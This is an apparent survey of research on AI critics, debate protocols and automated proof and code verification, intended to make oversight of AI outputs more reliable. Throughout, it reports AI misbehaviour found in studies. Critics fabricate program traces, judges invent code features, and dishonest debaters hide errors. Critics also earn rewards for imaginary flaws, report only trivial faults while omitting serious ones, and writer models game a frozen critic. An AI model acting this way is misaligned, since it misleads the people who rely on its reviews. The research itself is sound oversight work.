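In another task, the critic correctly objected that the program failed when n = 0. The program printed 4 instead of 1. The critic had wrongly predicted that it would print 0, but the counterexample was still valid. Running the program once with n = 0 would have shown the failure, but the gpt-oss-20B judge wrongly claimed that the code had a special case for n = 0 and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

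Critics also made up evidence. One traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that reduced a counter, and reported an output of −1 where the program printed 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. Critics objected to correct solutions in 3–11% of code reviews and 1–2% of puzzle reviews. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false program trace is easy to make plausible, while a false puzzle rule has to fit several worked examples.

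In 35–70% of wrong acceptances of programs, judges had worked through only the test cases that the proposer or critic supplied. This is risky even when every supplied case is genuine. A proposer could defend the second-largest-value function with `[1, 2, 3]` and `[5, 9, 7]`, and a judge who tried only those would never see it fail. Similarly, in nearly all the wrong acceptances on the puzzles, the judge adopted the proposer's rule and then confirmed that the answer followed it.

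Telling judges to be more sceptical didn't reliably fix this. The original instructions required the judge to trace an example, distrust the proposer's defence and find a concrete failing input before rejecting an answer. In one case, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of a bug that a line in the program already prevented. It then gave two different traces of the same example, neither of which matched the real output.

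Removing the sceptical instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's consultancy score by 8 points and barely changed its debate score, so the advantage of debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The 7.3 figure is probably the better estimate for that pair. But the same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, partly because the model began to return badly formatted verdicts.

### Ranking models without an answer key

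Marro and colleagues used local checks to rank models on mathematics problems that have no trusted answers. They counted an answer as correct if no critic produced an upheld witness against it.

Eight models each wrote one question, with a proposed answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics, making 352 questions. The other models tried to find faults in the proposed answers, and a single upheld critique removed a question. Each model had up to five attempts at each question. The four strongest models got all their questions through, while GPT-3.5 got only 8 of its 44 through. In total, 271 questions survived.

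The seven other models then tried to answer each surviving question, and the model that wrote it acted as critic. If the critic objected to an answer, the two models could debate the objection for up to five turns each. A panel of the remaining models then voted, and people decided the cases where the vote was not unanimous.

The authors accepted 1,201 answers and objected to about 620. The panels upheld 566 of the objections, rejected 10 and left 44 to people. Counting preliminary experiments and disputes about the questions themselves, people made 186 rulings in about 90 hours. These adjudicators had a master's degree or PhD in mathematics or computer science and still averaged nearly half an hour per ruling, so even a single claim about university-level mathematics is not always quick to check.

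The resulting ranking agreed fairly well with the models' scores on three mathematics competitions that have answer keys, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85.

Marro and colleagues then replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. Even when GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o adjudicated, the ranking of answerers correlated at 0.98 or higher with the ranking from human rulings. They conclude that weak models can judge claims about much stronger ones very reliably.

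### How much the agreement shows

The ranking is an easy test for an adjudicator to pass. It draws on 1,897 results, and people decided objections to answers in only 44 of them. If the weak models replaced people only on those claims, they could have changed at most 2.3% of the results, which would rarely reorder eight models of very different abilities. Direct agreement with the human rulings is better evidence, and it was high for every model. But the human adjudicators were allowed to use language models, so some of that agreement may be between language models.

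The judge models were also told to treat a concession as proof that the critic was right. This saves work when the concession is sincere. But a model that concedes too easily would lose even with a correct answer, and the concession would be the judge's only evidence against that answer.

In one published case, an answer gave the formula for one measure of an operator's size, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, but called it the trace norm. The difference is easy to check with an example. If the operator is self-adjoint and its non-zero eigenvalues are 3 and 4, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is 5 (the square root of 9 + 16) and the trace norm is 7. The answering model admitted the mistake, and every judge except GPT-3.5 upheld the critique. GPT-3.5 voted for the answering model, although it described the critique as valid in its explanation.

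In another test, Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4-high, which is stronger than any of the eight models, as a stand-in for the truth. It judged only 15.7% of GPT-3.5's answers correct but agreed with 95.3% of GPT-3.5's critiques. Across the eight models, the share of answers it judged correct ranged from 16% to 99%, while its agreement with their critiques stayed between 88% and 96%. Marro and colleagues take this as evidence that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

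The published F1 scores suggest that the agreement rates cover only one kind of verdict, probably objections. If a comparison contains objections but no approvals, an agreement rate of a always gives an F1 score of 2a / (1 + a). For GPT-3.5 that is 0.976, exactly the published score, and the other seven scores match to within about 0.001. If the rates do cover only objections, 95.3% means that when GPT-3.5 reported an error, there usually was one. It doesn't measure how many errors GPT-3.5 missed, and a critic that objects only to blatant mistakes would score just as well.

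GPT-5.4-high can also be wrong, and it may miss the same errors as the models it grades. People could have estimated its error rate by checking a random sample of its judgments, including cases where it agreed with the critic.

A test for contradictions depends less on knowing the right answer. If two surviving answers to the same question can't both be true, at least one error has escaped every critic. GPT-5.4-high found such a conflict in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2%. The rate was 14.5–18.3% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. The low rate among the strongest models is encouraging, but the test would not detect a mistake they share.

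### When the reference answer is wrong

Experiments like these need a reference answer, and a judge can look wrong when the reference answer is the one that is wrong. In Elasky and colleagues' earlier work with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, judges appeared to accept wrong programs 90% of the time after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced the increase to vague task descriptions and faulty tests.

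One task was to produce a series covering a range of dates, including both the start and end dates. From 1 to 10 January is ten days, but the test's expected answer was nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge was marked wrong for accepting them. A later review, mostly by AI models, flagged problems in 646 of the tasks and rediscovered nine of ten bugs that users had already reported.

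## Which errors leave no counterexample to show?

A critic can sometimes recognise a bad answer without being able to show what is wrong with it. A judge who accepts only counterexamples that hold up ignores that information. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how much a critic can recognise but not show, using a single model that could write answers, assess whether an answer was flawed, and criticise it.

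### Verdicts and critiques from the same model

The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Contractors produced thousands of questions, summaries, verdicts and critiques, and the researchers trained one model on all of them. If its verdicts were better than its critiques, that couldn't be because a stronger model had given the verdicts.

The researchers first tested whether the critiques helped people. Contractors listed every fault they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques to copy or edit. They found about 50% more faults with the critiques. In the model's own summaries, they found at least one fault 54% of the time when working alone and 78% of the time with the critiques.

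A longer list of faults could just mean that people had accepted bad critiques. To check this, the researchers had contractors write misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw that the writer recorded. Other contractors found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help, which is still less than half. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest. Most of the extra faults were minor, though people also found more serious ones.

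### Measuring the gap

To compare verdicts with critiques, Saunders and colleagues used each to choose between two answers to the same question. The verdict method picks the answer that the model rates as less likely to be flawed. In the critique method, the model criticises both answers, a person rates how valid and serious each critique is, and the method picks the answer with the less damaging critique. The gap between the methods is the quality of answers chosen by verdict minus that of answers chosen by critique.

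Suppose half of a model's answers are good. Half of all pairs contain one good answer and one bad one, and the choice matters only in these mixed pairs. If the verdict is correct in 80% of mixed pairs, the chosen answer is good 65% of the time overall.

Suppose the model can name a real flaw in 40% of bad answers, and the person dismisses every false complaint. In the remaining 60% of mixed pairs, the person has to guess and is right half the time. With the critiques, the person therefore chooses correctly in 70% of mixed pairs and gets a good answer 60% of the time overall, which is 5 percentage points lower than with the verdict.

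The gap can also be negative. If the verdict in this example were no better than a coin toss, it would lead to a good answer 50% of the time, 10 points less than the critiques. The critiques do better because someone checks them but not the verdict. The model can therefore suggest a flaw it has little confidence in, and a wrong suggestion does no harm.

The verdict method did better than critiques on summaries and logical formulas, and its lead on summaries stayed about the same as models got larger. Critiques did better on addition, alphabetical ordering and reading-comprehension questions, where a program did the checking. Giving the person eight critiques of each summary instead of one helped, but apparently not enough to match the verdict method.

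Saunders and colleagues conclude that the model may have relevant knowledge that it doesn't put into its critiques. Similarly, most people can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photo doesn't show a dog.

Saunders and colleagues also mention a less flattering explanation, that the model might recognise a contractor's writing style and guess that this contractor's summaries are often flawed. Such a verdict would beat the critiques without any insight into the summary, and it would stop working when a new contractor arrived. A judge who sees only the verdict can't tell whether it reflects insight into the summary or a guess about the contractor.

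These were 2022 models trained only to imitate people, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. The CriticGPT study found the opposite pattern in some cases, where critics caught bugs that a verdict-only model had confidently missed. Critiques and verdicts can therefore each contain information that the other lacks.

Ignoring the verdict could also cause harm during training. If developers penalise only the flaws that a critic can explain, a model may learn to write answers whose flaws nobody can explain. Saunders and colleagues warn that such answers would look good to people without being good.

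### Long arguments with an error nobody can find

In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on debates between people in which the honest side often did not know where the error was. According to BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the post, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

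Prime numbers again provide an example. If p is an odd prime, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but this calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can run the same test on a thousand-digit number in moments. But if that number is the product of two primes of similar size, no existing computer could find those primes in a reasonable time.

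Suppose Alice claims such a number is prime. She splits its possible divisors, up to the square root, into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. Exactly one of these thousand claims is false. Bob knows from the remainder test that she is wrong, but he doesn't know which claim to dispute. If he has to pick one, he will almost certainly pick a true one and lose. Alice doesn't need to know where the error is either.

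Bob could win this debate by showing the judge the remainder, which is a different kind of witness. Many questions have no such shortcut. A doctor might have good reasons to doubt that a treatment works but still be unable to find the mistake in a thousand-step argument that it does.

According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the dishonest strategy is also computationally efficient, while the honest opponent has to solve a much harder problem. Doubly-efficient debate, described earlier, avoids this imbalance by assuming that a model can write out its whole computation in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out computation may be far too long to produce, even when the model's own computation is short. The debaters then have to split the problem into smaller ones, and the honest debater again faces the harder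 task.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks her answer into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true instead of looking for the false one. Alice must then pick one of Bob's estimates and say whether it is too high or too low.

In the example, Bob could give each of the thousand claims a 99.9% chance of being true. He would then expect one of them to be false, which fits his view that the number isn't prime. Alice has to show that he is wrong about a particular range, but she doesn't know where the divisor is either.

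The protocol is useful only if arguments are stable, meaning that their conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. Alice's argument is very unstable. If every estimate rose from 99.9% to 100%, the conclusion would change from "not prime" to "prime". So an honest Alice with a real prime might be unable to win with this argument, because she would have to show that an estimate was off by a tenth of a percentage point. Stability isn't needed for safety, since an honest estimator can defeat a false argument without it.

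In this solution, Bob gives probabilities, which are small verdicts, instead of looking for a counterexample. He can defeat a false argument without identifying the false step.

### Omissions, scattered faults and matters of taste

Many bad answers fail because something is missing. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. Each model tried each problem four times, and 2,945 of the 4,000 proof attempts fell short of full marks. The table gives the main reason for each failure and the evidence a critic could typically offer.

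| Main reason | Share | What a critic could point to |
|---|---|---|
| Missing the central idea | 41.2% | Often no false step, only steps that don't reach the conclusion |
| Proving the wrong thing | 20.0% | The question, set beside what the proof shows |
| Missing or unreadable proof | 11.0% | The missing or unreadable part |
| False lemma (a supporting claim) | 9.8% | A counterexample to the lemma |
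| Faulty induction | 6.9% | A case where one step doesn't lead to the next |
| Unjustified leap | 4.9% | The doubtful step, which may still be true |
| Missing cases | 3.9% | A case that the proof doesn't cover |
| Other mathematical errors | 2.4% | Depends on the error |

Counterexamples apply most clearly to false lemmas, but false lemmas were the main reason for fewer than one failure in ten. Each proof received only one main reason, so a proof that lacked the central idea may also have contained a false step. Still, a critic that could submit only counterexamples would often have none to submit for the most common kind of failure.

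A critic can point to concrete evidence of some omissions. In most of its critiques, Saunders and colleagues' model claimed that a summary had left something out, and a critic can support such a claim by quoting the missing passage. But as with the story set in Minecraft, a reader still has to judge whether the passage belonged in the summary.

Other faults are spread across a whole system. Suppose a web page makes 200 database requests, one after another, and each takes a hundredth of a second. The page takes two seconds to load, although every request is reasonably fast. A critic can time the page to show that it is slow, but cannot point to a faulty line, because the problem is the design. A reviewer who checks one request at a time will approve them all.

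When people want different things from an answer, every version may be open to criticism. Saunders and colleagues' contractors agreed about 75% of the time when they compared two answers, and no more often when they compared critiques, so breaking the judgment into specific complaints didn't make agreement easier. For proofs, by contrast, the two-part critic described earlier did much better when it judged one proposed error at a time. Critiques on matters of taste can still be useful, because each reader can decide which complaints to care about.

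### Misread problems

A model can get an answer wrong by misreading the question. Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 10 are at most 3, and the model reads "at most" as "at least". It correctly counts the numbers from 3 to 10 and answers 8, but the right answer is 3.

In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) describe a system that checks answers in small steps, and explain why it can miss errors like this one. One model answers the question. Another rewrites the answer as a list of facts that changes from step to step, and gives a reason for each change, which can be a citation, a computation or something stated in the problem. Other models then check whether the reason accounts for everything that changed. If an argument assumes without saying so that a number is positive, the assumption has to appear on the list, where a model can check whether it is justified.

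This makes some omissions visible. Saldivar and Slivinski tested the system on 95 proofs, each with one planted error. It caught 29 of the 32 hidden assumptions, while the underlying model caught only 20 when it judged each proof as a whole. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors, misapplied theorems and circular arguments.

If an error leaves no trace in the list of facts and every step passes its check, nobody can find the error by checking the list alone. Saldivar and Slivinski state this as a formal result, though it is nearly true by definition. Their two examples are more informative: a misreading, such as "at most" for "at least", and a term whose meaning shifts during the argument.

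Suppose four households on a street earn $30,000 each and a fifth earns $100,000. The fifth household's income then rises to $120,000, which raises the average by 9%. A writer who reports this increase and then says "the average household is better off" has switched from the mean to the typical household, whose income hasn't changed. Someone who checks each sentence separately may accept both uses of "average".

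One model in the system compares the starting facts with the original question and should catch some misreadings. None of the 95 planted errors was a misreading, so the test doesn't measure how often the model catches them.

Saldivar and Slivinski also compared their system with plain verdicts on 185 difficult questions. The system accepted 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key. They then asked Claude Opus and a GPT-5.5 model for a single confidence score on each answer and took each model's top 105, of which 97 and 98 were right, respectively. Checking individual steps selected answers no more accurately than asking for a single score.

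The methods did make different mistakes, however. The step-by-step system shared only two of its wrong acceptances with Claude Opus and four with GPT-5.5, though these counts are approximate because the paper's lists of the system's errors don't quite agree. Requiring all three methods to agree raised accuracy to 97% (65 of 67 accepted answers) but left nearly two-thirds of the answers without approval. A majority vote accepted 109 answers, of which 102 were right, only slightly better than using GPT-5.5's confidence scores alone.

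### Checkers that test the wrong claim

A critic may produce a valid witness for a claim slightly different from the one in dispute. Half of the problems that Zhang and colleagues used require a specific object as well as a proof, and a short program checks the object. The program has to test exactly what the problem requires.

One problem has n² stations on a mountain and two companies that each run k cable cars. It asks for the smallest k that guarantees that some pair of stations is linked by both companies. The answer is n² − n + 1. In the version with a checker, n is 33, so the answer is 1,057. The model must supply an arrangement in which each company has 1,056 cars and no pair of stations is linked by both.

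You can build one by putting the 1,089 stations in 33 rows of 33. One company runs cars along the rows, and the other runs cars up the columns. Two different stations can't share both a row and a column, so the companies never link the same pair.

An arrangement that passes the check proves that 1,056 cars are too few. It covers only n = 33, and proving that 1,057 cars are enough takes a separate argument. The checker also has to follow journeys that use several cars, because those count as links. If it checked only direct rides, it would accept arrangements in which both companies link the same two stations.

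Zhang and colleagues call this kind of mismatch "target drift". They have a model compare the original question with the requested object and the checker's code, and people then review the result. They also run every checker on an object they believe is correct. This exposes checkers that are too strict, but a checker that accepted everything would pass, so the reviewers have to spot checkers that are too lenient themselves.

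A good checker's result can conflict with a correct verdict. GPT-5.5 received full marks for a proof about tiling shapes with dominoes but didn't supply an object that the checker accepted. The proof was complete, so the failed check wasn't evidence against it. On another problem, GPT-5.5 scored six marks out of seven for a proof that relied on a "standard zig-zag deletion pattern" it never spelled out. It couldn't produce the object there either, but this time the failure pointed to a real gap in the proof.

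### Critics that show only some flaws

If the check is sound, it stops a critic from inventing flaws, but the judge still sees only the flaws that the critic reports. One randomly chosen example from Saunders and colleagues is a summary of a politician's views on human rights. The model wrote five different critiques of it, all about the misspelling of "principles" as "principals". The complaint is correct, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether the summary is accurate.

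Suppose 1,000 answers each contain a spelling mistake, and 300 of them also contain a serious error. If a critic always reports only the spelling mistake, the judge will uphold its counterexample every time but learn nothing about the serious errors. The chance that any given answer has a serious error will stay at 30%.

A critic's omissions would be harder to notice if it reported serious flaws in most answers but omitted them in a few. Everything it reported would pass the check, so its record would look perfect. Training that rewards easily confirmed complaints could produce this pattern without any intention to deceive, and Saunders and colleagues suspected that their model's ratings of its own critiques favoured nitpicks over serious flaws. Developers can design rewards that discourage trivial complaints, but they first need a way to recognise the serious flaws a critic left out.

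A separate verdict can provide a warning. If a model rates an answer as very likely to be seriously wrong but reports only a spelling mistake, the judge has a reason to keep looking. The verdict gives no such warning if the model hides the flaw there too.

### When the critic finds nothing

*Theorist Toolbox* used Claude Opus 4.8 to propose results in economic theory and OpenAI's Codex to try to refute them. Codex overturned three claims. One was that a method of adjusting grades never gave students an incentive to choose easier courses. Codex found a small example in which it did, so the claim was true only on average. Another was that a system of payments would balance its budget. Codex proved that no smooth payment rule with the required incentives could do so, which settled the matter more completely than a single counterexample would have.

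When Codex found nothing, a person still had to consider whether it had missed an error. The claim then went through numerical tests, where possible, and a final review. The guide treats "the verifier found nothing" as evidence to record, not as approval. The strength of that evidence depends on how often Codex finds errors of the relevant kind, but the work covers a single research problem and doesn't report that rate. If a critic could never have shown a particular kind of error, its failure to find one is not evidence that the claim is free of such errors.

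Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are flawed. A counterexample could expose 200 of them, but the other 100 misread the question in ways that no counterexample check can detect. A perfect critic exposes all 200 and raises no false alarms. Of the remaining 800 answers, 100 (12.5%) are flawed. Running the critic again or giving it more time won't reduce that figure.

Suppose we add a second critic that gives only a verdict, and it rejects half of the misread answers and 5% of the 700 correct ones. That leaves 715 answers, of which 50 (7%) are flawed. But the second critic has also rejected 35 correct answers, and it can't show what was wrong with the 50 flawed answers it rejected.

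## How can critics be trained and used so that their evidence holds up?

A critic rewarded only for its verdicts can do well in training without describing any real flaw. Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek ran into this problem when they trained a critic of mathematical proofs (*DeepSeekMath-V2*, 2025).

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the score

DeepSeek's critic reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds and gives the proof a score s′. The score is 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Mathematicians had already given each training proof a score s on the same scale. At first, the critic's reward was

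R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the experts gave 0 to the proof about circles described earlier, which never shows that a shortest curve exists. A critic that scores it 0 because of an imaginary arithmetic mistake gets the full reward of 1, while one that finds the real gap but scores the proof 0.5 gets only 0.5.

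Shao and colleagues therefore added a third factor:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_meta comes from meta-verification. Here, a second model rates whether the reported flaws exist and justify the critic's score. The critic that imagined an arithmetic mistake should now earn 0. The critic that found the real gap still earns something, though the second model may mark it down for scoring the proof too generously.

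To train the second model, experts rated a set of the critic's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1. The model then learned by reinforcement learning to list the problems with an analysis and predict the experts' rating. Its reward had only the format and score factors, so it could still earn the full reward by predicting the right rating for the wrong reasons. That matters less here, because the critic's reward uses only the rating.

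On proofs held back from training, the critic's analyses apparently improved, with their average quality rising from 0.85 to 0.96. The scores it gave the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the second model that measured this improvement had also supplied the reward, so the critic may partly have learned what that model accepts. New ratings from experts would have been better evidence.

Kong and colleagues tested the same idea by measuring verdicts, which don't depend on the second model's opinion. They trained one version of a critic on verdicts alone and another on both verdicts and reasons. The first rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs and the second 72.1%, and both accepted about 66% of correct ones. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference amounts to a few proofs.

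The mix of training proofs made a larger difference. When Kong and colleagues added more difficult proofs, most of them flawed, the critic rejected 79.8% of flawed proofs but accepted only 56.8% of correct ones. They then had models repair about 1,200 flawed proofs and added the repaired versions as correct examples. With these added, the critic accepted 81.4% of correct proofs and rejected 77.0% of flawed ones. CriticGPT, whose training examples mostly contained bugs, might also have benefited from more correct examples.

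### Labelling new proofs without experts

Shao and colleagues also used meta-verification to label new proofs for training:

1. The critic analyses a proof n times.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, the system makes m separate assessments of whether the flaw is real. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
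4. If no reported flaw survives, the proof gets a 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose n is 8, m is 3 and k is 2, and that three analyses score a proof 0 while the other five score it 1. If the assessments confirm two of the three low scores, the proof's label is 0. If they confirm only one, the proof gets no automatic label.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but they don't give a figure. The rule is stricter about low scores than high ones, since a proof can get a 1 because the critic missed its flaw n times.

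### Letting an outside check decide

A critic is less likely to be rewarded wrongly when its evidence is checked against something other than a model's opinion. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short biographies while a critic named one fact in each that was likely to be wrong. An external validator compared the fact with Wikipedia. If the fact was wrong, the critic earned a point, and otherwise the writer did. When the model wrote programs, the critic proposed a test case instead.

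The critic's method raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 fact checks. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 439,000 checks. Training on a learned score, with no fact-checking, reached 72.3%.

FactScore checked facts during training and also measured the final results, so some of the gain could come from errors it doesn't detect. The method that checked every fact had the same advantage, so comparing the two methods is fairer than relying on the 88.9% alone.

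The gains on programming were small. The average score across several benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2, compared with 52.3 for a method that used ready-made test cases. The critic's method ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million, but it also used about 2,000 problems instead of 22,000, so it ran roughly a quarter as many tests per problem.

The critic was useful only because a reliable validator checked its claims. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's answers with random ones, training made a smaller model's biographies slightly less accurate.

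Pictures allow a different kind of mechanical check. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained critics to draw a box around the part of an image that didn't match the request. A program compared the critic's box with a reference box, dividing the area the two boxes shared by the total area they covered. For comparison, the researchers trained other critics to explain the fault in words and had a model judge the explanations.

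The two kinds of critic gave almost equally accurate verdicts, at 66.1% and 66.2% for one base model and 67.1% and 67.0% for another. But the program scored a box in about 0.02 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times faster than the model judged an explanation. Boxes also give a critic fewer ways to get an undeserved reward through persuasive wording. However, a box shows only where the fault is, so a critic can mark the right object for the wrong reason.

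Zhang and colleagues also found a problem with multiplying the rewards for verdicts and evidence, as DeepSeek does: a critic that wrongly approves a flawed image gets no feedback on where the fault was. If a weak critic rejects only 10% of flawed images, it learns where to place its boxes from only those 10%. Training the two skills as separate tasks worked better, although the verdict task then rewards correct verdicts without requiring evidence.

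### Training critics against an opponent

Critics need many errors to train on, and hiring experts to supply them is expensive. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues produced the errors by training two copies of a model against each other. One copy, the "sneaky generator", altered a correct step in a mathematical solution. The other, the critic, had to judge whether a step was correct and explain why.

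To check that the altered step contained a real error, the researchers had a third model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They used the altered step only if the original led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered version never did. The critic earned +1 and the generator −1 if the critic caught the error, and the rewards were reversed if it missed it.

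Over two rounds, the critic's accuracy on the ProcessBench test rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. On DeltaBench, which uses longer solutions, its average accuracy rose from 54.9% to 60.5%. The share of correct steps it recognised there rose from 45.9% to 68.2%, but the share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. Someone who wants a critic mainly to catch errors in long solutions might prefer the earlier version.

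This game has the same weakness as DeepSeek's original reward, because the critic writes an explanation but its reward depends only on whether it classified the step correctly. The generator describes the error it plans to insert, so a further check could compare that description with the critic's explanation.

The generator and critic also have to be well matched. After one round, the generator fooled the newest critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. The researchers then paired the new generator with the older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training on those games produced the 77.7% result.

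A critic that stops learning can become worse at exposing errors. When Wu and colleagues froze their code critic, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within a few rounds. Its tests had become minor variations of one another, and the model writing the programs learned to avoid them without fixing its bugs. The share stayed above 39% for a critic that kept training.

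In the smaller model, freezing the critic raised the share of correct facts in biographies from 81.7% to 82.5%. But the writer achieved this by including fewer facts, and its average number of correct facts fell from 21.6 to 17.8.

### Running a critic several times

Even a well-trained critic can miss an error on one reading and catch it on the next. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) study running the critic several times and rejecting the proof if it finds a flaw on any pass.

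Suppose a critic has a 40% chance of catching a flaw on each of eight independent passes. The chance that all eight miss it is 0.6⁸, or about 2%, so requiring eight approvals catches the flaw 98% of the time. A majority vote would catch it only 17% of the time, less often than a single pass, because at least five of the eight passes would have to catch the flaw. Huang and colleagues likewise found that majority voting barely helped.

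Repeated readings also produce more false alarms. If each pass has a 5% chance of rejecting a correct proof, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

Real passes are far from independent, because a model tends to make the same mistakes each time. When Kong and colleagues required all eight passes of their critic to approve a proof, the critic rejected 85.0% of flawed proofs, up from 77.0% with a single pass, and accepted 79.4% of correct ones, down from 81.4%. If the passes had been independent, it would have rejected nearly every flawed proof but accepted only 19% of the correct ones.

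Some of the apparent harm is not harm at all. Huang and colleagues reviewed cases in which a critic had rejected olympiad solutions that human graders had marked correct:

| Critic | Found a critical error | Found a minor error | Objection was nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the stronger critics, about half or more of these rejections identified critical errors that the graders had missed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much weaker model, 18 of the 20 rejections were nonsense. Rejecting a proof after any objection is therefore much safer with a strong critic.

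Changing what the critic reads can help more than having it reread the same text. Huang and colleagues' progressive method, like the two-part critic described earlier, checks the whole proof first, then smaller pieces. It stops when it finds an error. On 1,000 olympiad solutions, this raised the share of flawed solutions that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct solutions it accepted from 92% to 85%.

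### Checking each reported flaw

A judge can keep most of the benefit of repeated passes by checking each objection before counting it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 proofs are flawed, and the critic catches flaws and raises false alarms at the rates above. Each pass raises at most one objection. A checker confirms 90% of real flaws and 10% of false alarms. For simplicity, assume all its decisions are independent.

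| Rule for rejecting a proof | Flawed proofs rejected | Correct proofs rejected | Share of rejections deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass objects | 120 | 35 | 77% |
| Any of eight passes objects | 295 | 236 | 56% |
| The checker confirms at least one objection | 292 | 28 | 91% |
| The checker confirms at least two objections | 254 | 0.5 | 99.8% |

Checking the objections removes 208 false rejections and misses only three more flawed proofs. Requiring two confirmed objections, as in the DeepSeek example with k = 2, removes nearly all the remaining false rejections but misses another 38 flawed proofs. This stricter rule may suit someone who needs very reliable labels for training, but it would be a poor choice for a safety review, where one confirmed serious flaw should be enough to reject.

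These figures are too optimistic if the critic and the checker share blind spots, because the checker might then confirm eight versions of the same false objection.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate version of this approach. A model rewrites a proof as short blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument. It checks every block separately, and a "calibrator" then decides which of the reported errors matter.

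One olympiad proof showed that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as if every non-zero number in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The critic could spot the mismatch without rereading the whole proof because the earlier result was written out beside the later step.

On a set of olympiad solutions, eight passes of this method caught around 90% of the wrong steps, about as many as eight ordinary readings did, but wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps. The results were worse without the calibrator.

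The calibrator also lets people choose how strict to be. An author preparing a paper may want to know about a missing assumption that is easy to add, while someone deciding whether to trust the theorem may not. This choice matters most for over-strict critics such as GPT-5.5-xhigh. In Kong and colleagues' error analysis, excessive strictness explained 94 of its 95 rejections of correct proofs.

### Deciding what to do with the critic's report

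The evidence so far supports a fairly simple rule for judges:

- If a serious witness passes a reliable check, reject the answer.
- If the critic says "flawed" but has no witness that passes, investigate further.
- If the critic finds nothing, become more confident only to the extent that the search would have found a flaw.

A confirmed minor flaw usually calls for a correction, unless the task demanded a perfect answer.

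How much to investigate an answer depends on how much time would be wasted by accepting a flawed one. If that would waste ten hours, and a full review takes two hours and always finds the flaw, the review is worthwhile when the chance of a flaw is above 20%. In the earlier worked example, that chance was 63% after a bare verdict of "flawed" and 46% after the critic's witness failed, so a review is worthwhile in both cases. When the critic raised no flag, the chance was only 10%, too low to justify a review. If accepting a flawed answer would waste 100 hours, the threshold falls to 2%, and even unflagged answers are worth reviewing.

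The next table shows how much to conclude when a critic finds nothing, assuming that the chance of a flaw was 30% before the critic looked and that the judge has dismissed any false alarms.

| Share of flaws the search would catch | Chance of a flaw if it finds none |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 98% | under 1% |

It can be hard to tell which row applies. Barkallah and colleagues tested critics on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected known errors. After eight passes, the critics still missed about 40% of those errors, which matches the third row. Someone who assumed the passes were independent might have expected the fourth.

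Running a critic more times may not find many more errors. Barkallah and colleagues also tested their method on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems, in which mathematicians had found 24 errors. One run found 66% of the errors. If runs were independent, a second would have raised that to 88%, but many runs raised it only to 71%. A judge should therefore test the critic on answers with known errors of the relevant kind, rather than estimate its coverage from the number of runs.

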